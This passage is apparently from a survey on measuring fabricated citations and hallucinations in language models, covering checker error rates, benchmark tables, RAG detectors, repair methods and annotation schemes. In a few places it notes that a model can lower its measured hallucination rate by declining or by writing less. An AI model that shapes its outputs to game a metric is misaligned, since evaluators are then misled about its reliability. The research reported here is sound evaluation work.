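Nine of the 13 are what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One has the correct arXiv identifier for the 2023 paper Self-Refine, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, partly because some altered titles no longer led to the real paper.

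The new rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Claude, an AI assistant, helped prepare the verdicts, and İlter was the only person who reviewed them. The rate describes papers that researchers chose to post, so it does not measure how often a model invents references when asked for them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

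When fabrications are this rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches all 14 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the real ones. It will flag about 200 real references (0.02 × 9,986), so only 14 of its 214 flags, or about 7 percent, will be correct. In general, if *b* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of fabrications that the checker catches and *f* the share of real references it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

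bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

A citation checker's flags are less reliable when few of the references it checks are invalid. *GhostCite* tested references from 13 models released between late 2024 and September 2025, in some cases with web search on. About half the references were invalid, and a hand check of 400 flags found that 98 percent were correct. The same software then checked 2.2 million references in published papers and flagged 2,530. Only 29.2 percent of the flagged references were invalid, while 51.4 percent were real works and the rest were websites or other nonacademic sources. Most flags were wrong because, although the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand references, even fewer references were invalid.

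The best independent checker that Kim and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, caught 47.6 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of the valid ones. They estimate that if 2 percent of references were faulty, about 16 percent of its flags would be correct. At İlter's rate of 0.14 percent, only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

A second check can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. In the example with 10,000 references, another checker with the same error rates would wrongly flag only about 4 of the 200 real references that the first one flagged, so 14 of the remaining 18 flags would be correct. But a thesis or workshop paper that is missing from one database is often missing from others, so automated checkers tend to make the same mistakes. ICLR therefore had at least three people review each paper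 with flagged references before rejecting any. Human review takes a lot of work. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to review its 2,530 flags.

Researchers can estimate how common fabricated references are without judging every flagged one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found no match for 4.9 percent. Removing nonacademic sources reduced this to 2.33 percent, and repairing badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54 percent. After a further search in Google Scholar, they used the unmatched rate from before 2023 as a baseline for ordinary errors and attributed the later increase to language models. By August 2025 that increase had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv. The method assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common after the baseline period, and it cannot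 identify which references are fabricated.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can pass every check that its source exists and still mislead the reader, as when a false claim about Claude Shannon's birthplace links to the real Wikipedia article on him. Zhao and colleagues consider such citations harder to detect than citations to nonexistent sources. They also consider them more common, and Fan and colleagues found the same in their tests.

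Correcting addresses might turn some reference failures into content-grounding failures. If a model invents a claim and its source, urlhealth can flag the address, and the model may then attach a live page that covers the same subject but doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues tested whether the final addresses worked, but not whether the pages supported the answers.

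## Checking whether sources support the claims

Checking whether a cited page supports an answer means comparing the page with each claim in the answer. Researchers now usually give this job to a language model, called a judge. Its verdicts depend heavily on how much of the source it receives.

### Splitting an answer and checking each claim

Software usually splits the answer into atomic claims, retrieves evidence for each one, selects the most relevant passages, and has a judge compare the claim with them. The sentence "Shannon was born in Petoskey in 1916 and died in 2001" contains three atomic claims. Checking them separately can expose an invented detail in an otherwise true sentence.

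FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, helped make it standard to check each claim in an answer against evidence. It measures factual precision, the share of an answer's atomic claims that the evidence supports. An answer with 17 supported claims out of 20 scores 85 percent. A model can raise its precision by writing less, since the measure doesn't count what the answer leaves out.

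In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which adds web search to the procedure. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE's search service returns only snippets, the few lines that Google shows under each link. Evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document may never reach the judge. If an answer correctly gives the number of patients who left a drug trial, but only a table contains that number, SAFE may mark the claim as unsupported. SAFE may also make the opposite error. If a snippet reads "the drug reduced relapses", but the next sentence on the page limits the finding to women over 60, a claim that the drug reduces relapses in general would look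 well supported.

The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard in February 2026 reads more of the source:

1. A language model extracts atomic claims from the answer, keeping only those that have a citation.
2. A planning model writes a search query and receives five results. It then decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another search, up to a limit of five. At each step, the software can download the full text of about two web pages and one PDF.
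3. The software cuts the downloaded text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with these blocks and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

This is a clear improvement on snippets, but 1,500 words is only a fraction of most papers. A true claim may fail the check if the third step drops the paragraph that supports it.

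The judge's instructions are strict. For legal claims, the judge must fail a claim if the source supports only part of it or if any detail of the citation is wrong, including the year or page, and it may not correct obvious typos. Some of the claims that HalluHard counts as hallucinated are therefore overstatements or clerical errors rather than fabrications. Other rules are lenient. The extractor skips claims without a citation, and the judge treats error 404, the usual response for a missing page, as a technical problem. Some invented web addresses might therefore go uncounted, although the judge also searches for the source by name.

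To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

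HalluHard's judge was the best of the three automatic checkers on content, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But it beat SAFE by only seven or eight claims, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The students didn't check any legal or medical answers, and the judge could be more or less accurate on those.

### What HalluHard found

HalluHard contains 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming in Python, Scala, R and Elixir. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. After the model answers a seed question, another language model writes two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

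For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of these subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge instead checks each whole answer for nonexistent packages, imports and functions, and the programming rate is the share of answers containing at least one. The averages below therefore combine rates per claim with rates per answer.

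| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
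| Gemini 3 Pro | Off | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 51.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | Off | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | Off | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | Off | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Six other configurations, all without search, averaged between 64.8 and 79.5 percent. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the table.

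Search helped most with research and medicine, where Opus 4.5's rates fell by nearly two-thirds. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

On research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Either |
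|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Subtracting the reference failures from the last column leaves the claims that correctly cited a real source but went beyond what it supports. For GPT-5.2-thinking, these made up 47.2 percent of all claims without search (75.3 − 28.1) and 46.2 percent with it (52.6 − 6.4), so nearly all the improvement in its overall rate came from fewer reference failures. For Opus 4.5, search cut this share by half, from 45.4 to 22.6 percent.

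Search still made a correct reference a better sign that the claim was supported, because many more references were correct. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that failed on content fell from about 66 to 49 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking and from about 74 to 24 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone who followed a citation from GPT-5.2-thinking with search would usually have found the right paper, but about half the time the paper would not have fully supported the claim.

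Fan and colleagues attribute many of these failures to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers. Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent at low effort, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every level, while the number of distinct sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the average rates of Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 by less than half a percentage point.

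In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. In research conversations without search, models later repeated between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references from their first turn. GPT-5.2 had the highest share (34 of 166). Copying therefore probably explains only part of the increase. Follow-up questions may also call for finer details, which are harder to get right. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

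Another experiment tested when models abstain from answering, using 350 short questions about obscure real things and invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist. For both artworks and research papers, models abstained more often on invented items and did worse on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contained traces of the real items, so a guess about them is more likely to be right.

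Models don't always recognize invented things. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested accepted nonexistent npm packages with plausible names in 94 percent of cases. A request to write code with a package implies that the package exists, whereas a question about an artwork makes it easy for the model to say that it doesn't know the work.

### Detectors for answers with supplied documents

Checking is simpler when an answer comes from supplied documents, as in a company's RAG system, because the checker doesn't have to find the evidence. Some detectors use a language model to check whether the documents support the answer. Others compare the answer with the documents piece by piece.

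*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the second kind, called EAEV. It extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from the answer, finds the best-matching passage for each, and scores the match on wording, meaning and numbers. The number score is the Jaccard overlap between the numbers in the extracted phrase and those in the passage. If an answer claims that 14 patients left a trial and the passage mentions 12 patients and 14 hospitals, the overlap is 1/2, even though the 14 in the passage refers to hospitals.

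To catch accidental matches, EAEV alters the documents slightly, for example by removing punctuation or the best-matching passage, and scores each phrase again. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the match was accidental. This test could penalize true details that appear only once in the documents. Jia and colleagues then use the scores to train a language model that marks the unsupported names and numbers in an answer.

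EAEV was compared with 11 other detectors on RAGTruth, the usual test set for this task. Niu and colleagues released RAGTruth in 2024 with about 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported words. The tasks are answering questions, summarizing news and turning data into text. With Llama 2 13B, EAEV reached an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.824 for ReDeEP, 0.660 for semantic entropy and 0.655 for SelfCheckGPT.

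RAGTruth has weaknesses besides its reliance on old models. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared 23 available test sets against seven desirable properties, including natural errors and labels that people have checked, and found that none had all seven.

One problem is that the documents for RAGTruth's questions are short, with a median length of about 1,200 characters and a maximum of 2,800. Chen and colleagues built a new set, TRIVIA+, with documents of up to 94,000 characters. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as judge, its F1 score was 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The score for SelfCheckGPT, also using Claude, fell from 0.74 to 0.51. F1 depends partly on how common errors are, so some of the drop could reflect a different share of errors among the longer documents. ReDeEP could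 not process 14 to 22 percent of the TRIVIA+ answers because of the length.

Planted errors can also make a test too easy. Researchers built HaluEval, another collection, by having GPT-3.5 write wrong answers on purpose. A Mistral 7B detector trained on part of the set scored an F1 of 0.996 on the rest. The same method scored only 0.671 on the natural errors in RAGTruth's question-answering section.

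Labels from language models can inflate a judge's score. Even after training, the human annotators for TRIVIA+ were individually right only about 77 percent of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes per sentence. A model's labels would have been cheaper, but when they used them instead, the F1 score of the same Claude-based judge rose from 0.69 to 0.93, probably because the judge and the labels contained many of the same mistakes.

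Planted errors can be hard to detect. In November 2026, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues) tested 14 models on Chinese and English text with false details inserted. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the altered passages with about 84 percent accuracy, but most other models scored between 50 and 70 percent. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50. Nearly all the models were much worse at locating the false words and correcting them. On logs of AI agents at work, the best scores were 72.4 percent in English and 64.6 percent in Chinese.

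These results are compatible with the near-perfect score on HaluEval. The Mistral detector had trained on errors that the same model produced in the same way, so it could learn their style. Qiu and colleagues found that such training helps a model recognize particular patterns but does not transfer reliably to other data.

### Repairing unsupported claims

A system that detects an unsupported claim could delete or correct it before the user sees the answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat tried this in August 2026 on answers from RAGTruth. A Llama 2 13B detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 740 of these and none in the other 176.

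The software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen2.5 32B, acting as verifier, read each claim with its source and estimated the probability of support from the chances it gave to the words "Yes" and "No":

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

The system sent claims that scored below 0.5 for repair. One version deleted them, another tried to replace them with text from the source, and a third had a smaller model try to rewrite them. In one answer, a claim combined an arrest date missing from the source with a possible 15-year prison term that the source mentioned. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods removed only the date.

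Most of the claims the verifier flagged were in fact supported. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to human annotations, and the annotators had marked 1,206 of these as unsupported. The verifier caught 1,035 of the unsupported claims but also flagged 1,549 supported ones, for a precision of 0.401. It ranked claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.881. But supported claims were nearly five times as common as unsupported ones, so wrongly flagging 27 percent of them produced more false flags than correct ones.

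Those errors add up across the claims in an answer. If each supported claim has an independent 27 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, an answer with nine supported claims has a 94 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.73⁹). In practice, the system edited 83.5 percent of the answers that annotators had marked as clean, and the version that deletes claims removed an average of 2.7 from each one it edited.

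Three models judged whether the repairs had worked:

| Judge | Reduction in hallucinated answers, deletion | Reduction, rewriting | Clean answers judged hallucinated before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.2 points | 28.4 points | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 points | 20.9 points | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.3 points | 1.5 points | 97.7% |

The Qwen judge was the same model as the verifier, so the researchers added two judges from other developers. All three judges ranked deletion above rewriting, but Qwen's estimate of the benefit was nine times Gemma's for deletion and more than 18 times for rewriting. Gemma found hallucinations in almost every answer, before and after repair, so its figures could show little improvement.

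The ranking also favors systems that remove more text, and deleting everything would have produced a perfect score. On average, deletion kept 64.3 percent of the original text and rewriting kept 80.1 percent. The remaining text is not necessarily useful. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the restaurant's menu.

It is unclear whether editing the clean answers did any harm. Every judge found hallucinations in more than 74 percent of these answers before any repair, so either RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors or the judges were too strict. Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle this with their data, and nobody asked readers which version they preferred.

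### Requiring exact quotes

A model can also quote its source with each claim, so that the reader doesn't have to open it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models received the same sections from four American clinical guidelines and could not search the web. The researchers instructed them to follow every clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quote.

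Software checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and marked omissions. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotes alone supported every part of the claim. If the quotes supported only part of the claim and the claim included additional information, the model searched the supplied sections for the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with a matching quote | Claims fully supported by quotes | Claims fully supported after searching the sections |
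|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the models copied accurately but chose quotes that were too narrow for their claims. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but its quote covered the dose and purpose and not the starting date. Less often, a model presented a weak recommendation as a strong one or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone.

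The last column shows that the evidence for many of these details was elsewhere in the text the model had received, so the model had not invented them. Opus 5's 37.1 percent therefore measures how well it presented its evidence more than how often it was right. Longer sentences were harder to support in full, and Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that the quotes must cover every point, most models improved, though a gap remained.

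The verdicts look more reliable than those in the repair study. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without seeing the judge's answers. The judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The three judges in the repair study had kappas of only 0.07 to 0.48 with one another. Comparing one sentence with a short quote is much easier than searching a whole answer for errors.

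Software can check, without a judge, whether a quote appears in the source, and a match rules out an invented quotation. The quote may still not support the claim, as the gap between the first two columns shows. Even a quote that fully supports the claim may leave out an exception in the next sentence, which the judge would miss because it was given only the question, the claim and the quotes.

A quote can support a claim even when its source is wrong or outdated. Zhang and colleagues warn that an outdated guideline could fully support advice that doctors no longer follow. An exact quote from one of the bixonimania preprints could also support the claim that the disease exists.

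## How fabrications are classified and counted

To measure fabrication, researchers have to judge claims and also choose which questions to ask, which mistakes to count and what to divide the total by. Different choices can give very different rates for the same answers.

### Building an audit

An audit's results apply only to questions like those it sampled. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) started with a million real conversations between people and 25 chat models, held without web search between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, grouped them by topic, and left out topics dominated by stories or code. They then chose 400 conversations, taking more from larger topics. Within each topic, they chose the conversations closest to the center of the group, so unusual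 questions are probably underrepresented.

Three annotators independently labeled 200 of the conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator labeled the other 200. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4 percent) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8 percent).

Those rates depend on the codebook, the written rules for what to count. Ren and colleagues counted 157 replies that conflicted with facts, 85 that conflicted with the user's request and 9 that contradicted themselves or the conversation. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes the drug's effects. They label this a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, although the model may have invented nothing. The 157 factual conflicts, or 19.6 percent of replies, are closer to a fabrication rate, but they also include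 reasoning errors.

Researchers studying a search-augmented model have to record the exact model version, the date, whether search was on and whether the model used it. To measure recurrence, they also have to repeat the run several times, with a new search each time, and save copies of the retrieved pages.

A good codebook defines in advance how to label difficult cases. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) reproduces a one-page codebook for three annotators, who had to decide whether replies treated an invented claim as true. Each annotator saw only the claims and replies, in a different random order, with no details of the system's performance. They had to label a reply a cautious endorsement if it attributed the claim to an unnamed source. Replies that discussed the general topic but never mentioned the invented item had a separate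 label. These made up 29 percent of the final replies, so the results would have been very different if each annotator had decided how to treat them.

Researchers often revise their categories after a trial. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labeled 50 records of agents at work, then refined the categories until they agreed. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a similar process in which five language models helped develop the categories. Revision can make categories clearer, but testing them fairly requires new examples, because the annotators have already discussed the old ones.

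### Agreement between annotators

If errors are rare, two annotators who mark almost everything correct will usually agree, even if they read carelessly. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a November study in which GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease without retrieval, and GPT-4.1-mini checked its claims against guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then acted as a second judge for 906 of those claims.

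| | Second judge rejected | Second judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini rejected | 383 | 223 |
| GPT-4.1-mini accepted | 11 | 289 |

The two judges agreed on 672 claims, or 74.17 percent. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 66.9 percent of the claims and the second judge rejected 43.5 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would reject 29.1 percent of claims and both would accept 18.7 percent, so they would agree on 47.80 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.7417 − 0.4780) / (1 − 0.4780), or 0.505, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Ren and colleagues' annotators reached 0.591 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

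Agreement can be much higher when annotators have an answer key. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. For one of its two datasets, two annotators compared replies from 17 models with verified answers, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.977 for every model. One question was when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. One model answered 1945, which is the right year, but the verified answer shows that he graduated from the University of Damascus, a mistake that someone who checked only the date could easily have missed.

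In the competition's other dataset, kappa fell as the labels became more detailed. It was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the narrow type.

Annotators do much worse when they have to find unknown errors in long answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 answers to medical questions from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1, apparently without web search. The prompts for GPT-4.1 were designed to produce an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers labeled the answers section by section. Annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims, but they unanimously found an error in only six.

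Cecil and Freedman then used GPT-5 to look for more errors and sent 834 sections, most of them disputed, to new reviewers. Medical experts found errors in 692 of these sections, and fact-checkers found errors in 596. Judged against those reviews, an individual annotator had caught only about 20 percent of the errors.

When annotators miss most errors, deciding by majority vote leaves even more undetected. If three annotators each have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing an error, at least two of them will notice it only about 10 percent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), half the rate of one annotator working alone. A reviewer who checked everything flagged by any of the three could confirm up to 49 percent of the errors (1 − 0.8³).

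The choice of reference labels also determines how many of a detector's flags count as correct. Cecil and Freedman found that 2 percent of GPT-5's flags were correct under the annotators' unanimous labels, but 90 percent were correct after medical experts had reviewed the disputed sections. The 90 percent figure is somewhat inflated because the experts had reviewed those same flags. In new runs of GPT-5, about 82 percent of flags matched the expert-reviewed labels.

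The reviewers' verdicts are uncertain too. The reviewers saw comments about possible errors, which may have influenced them, and they sometimes counted missing information, which the original annotators had no instruction to mark. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81 percent of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67 percent.

Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) reported a kappa of 0.853 for two people who labeled replies as correct, incorrect or abstaining. But both had marked 19 replies as incorrect that the codebook classed as abstentions, because the model had only asked for missing information. After a wider review, the researchers changed 247 labels.

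An audit that examines only flagged claims will also miss errors that the checker accepted. Masimov and colleagues therefore asked a doctor to review 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample included all 11 accepted claims that the second judge disputed, of which 3 were wrong, and 89 of the 289 that it did not dispute, of which 2 were wrong. Weighting each group by its actual size gives

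(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2 percent.

The unweighted rate of 5 percent would be too high because the sample overrepresents disputed claims. With only five errors, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

### One answer under three schemes

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into 11 categories. Seven concern faithfulness: doing the wrong task, breaking a requirement, contradicting the supplied text, adding baseless information, omitting needed information, contradicting itself, and structuring the answer incoherently. The other four concern factuality: recalling a fact incorrectly, misinterpreting or confusing facts, inventing an entity, and inventing a claim about a real entity.

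Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, designed the PING scheme for deep research agents. It covers the agent's searches and intermediate notes as well as its final report, and has four categories:

- Propagation means that a later step builds on an earlier hallucination.
- Intent errors occur when the agent misinterprets the request or ignores part of it.
- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent retrieves important evidence but neglects it.
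- Grounding errors are either fabrications, which no retrieved evidence supports, or misattributions, where the cited page doesn't support the claim but another page may.

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a drug is safe and effective for people over 65. The agent finds a trial of patients aged 18 to 60, in which relapses fell by 30 percent and 12 patients dropped out because of side effects. It also finds a safety page that warns against taking the drug with blood thinners. The agent reports that the trial showed a 40 percent fall in relapses, cites the trial for the warning about blood thinners, and adds that a 2024 study by Keller confirmed the results. Keller's study doesn't exist, and the agent had also searched for the study's data on side effects.

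The table sorts these problems under HAD, PING and the distinction between reference and content-grounding failures.

| Problem | HAD | PING | Reference or content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent instead of 30 | Contradicts supplied text | Grounding: fabrication | Content | Correct the number |
| Warning cited to the trial | No clear category | Grounding: misattribution | Content | Cite the safety page |
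| Keller's study | Invented entity | Grounding: fabrication | Reference | Delete the claim |
| Evidence from the wrong age group | Breaks a requirement | Intent | Neither | Search for trials in older people |
| Side effects left out | Omits information | Noise-induced | Neither | Add them from the trial |
| Search for Keller's side effects | Not covered | Propagation | Neither | Check claims before searching further |

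PING puts the wrong percentage and the invented study in the same category, although an editor could use the trial page to correct only the percentage. HAD separates them but has no clear category for a true claim with the wrong citation. The distinction between misremembering a fact and misinterpreting one rarely affects how an editor would fix the error, and it is hard to apply. Xu and colleagues' own detector had F1 scores of only 0.36 and 0.27 for these two categories, mainly because it failed to detect many of the errors.

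If the trial page itself were false, the error could fit only HAD's factual categories, and only if the annotator knew the page was false.

Systems with similar combined error totals can need different remedies. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, with web search on, deep research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all had grounding errors in about 22 percent of claims. Fabrications made up 14.6 of OpenAI's 22.1 percentage points, but 9.8 of Perplexity's 22.0. Correcting citations would therefore help Perplexity's agent more.

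### Counting claims and answers

Suppose researchers check 100 answers with 12 claims each and find 60 false claims. The error rate per claim is 60/1,200, or 5 percent. If 20 answers contain three false claims each, 20 percent of answers are affected. If each false claim is in a different answer, 60 percent of answers are affected.

The distribution of errors across answers also affects the precision of the 5 percent estimate. Errors within one answer often have a common cause, so researchers should calculate the uncertainty from whole answers instead of treating all 1,200 claims as independent. The approximate 95 percent interval is 3.0 to 7.0 percent if the errors fall in 20 answers and 4.2 to 5.8 percent if they fall in 60.

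*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found a similar gap in answers to 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The systems used BM25 to retrieve passages from a stored text, not the web. The published claim rate appears to be the average of the rates for individual answers. The pooled rates below are estimates based on the paper's counts of hallucinated claims and its average number of claims per answer.

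| Model | Claims per answer | Average claim rate | Pooled claim rate | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 20.1% |

GPT-5 had a much lower claim rate than Mixtral, but the same share of its answers contained fabrications, partly because its answers were longer. GPT-4 did better than Mixtral on the average claim rate, slightly worse on the pooled rate and much worse on the share of answers affected. The share of answers affected is more useful to readers who rely on a whole answer, while the pooled rate better indicates how many corrections an editor would have to make.

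Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count claims the evidence contradicts but not those that merely lack support. These should never exceed the ordinary rates, but some do. For GPT-5 with BM25 on French-language civil law, the strict rate is 16.6 percent of answers and the ordinary rate is 8.3 percent. Either the two rates use different evidence or one of them is wrong, so comparing them doesn't reliably separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

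### Refusals, unverifiable claims and hard questions

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' own knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8 percent of questions. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0 percent and Gemma's was 58.7 percent, because Llama declined far more often. When declined questions are left out, the rates rise to 43.6 percent for Llama and 60.2 percent for Gemma.

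The choice of denominator can reverse a result. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models, without search, 142 factual questions both in full and with a key detail missing. The share of all prompts that received a wrong answer fell from 38.5 to 34.5 percent when the detail was missing, because models often asked for clarification. But the error rate among the questions they answered rose from 39.1 to 52.0 percent. Reporting both the error rate among answered questions and the share of questions answered avoids this confusion.

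In Churilov's figures, refusals to write code similarly lower the share of answers that contain an invented package, but not the share of package mentions that are invented. A refusal can also contain fabrications. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 replies that declined to describe something nonexistent and found false or invented information about related subjects in 17.2 percent of them.

Unverifiable claims need a separate count. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) classifies 5,540 of 85,022 claims as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.7 percent if the unverifiable claims are excluded from the total. If they are included, the rate is 6.5 percent when none of them counts as false and 9.1 percent when all of them do.

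Some tests use questions chosen because they cause errors. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions, kept the 75 with the highest hallucination scores, and added 25 that had no answer. One of the datasets in HalluScoring contains only questions that consistently triggered hallucinations. Such tests can expose weaknesses efficiently, but their error rates don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

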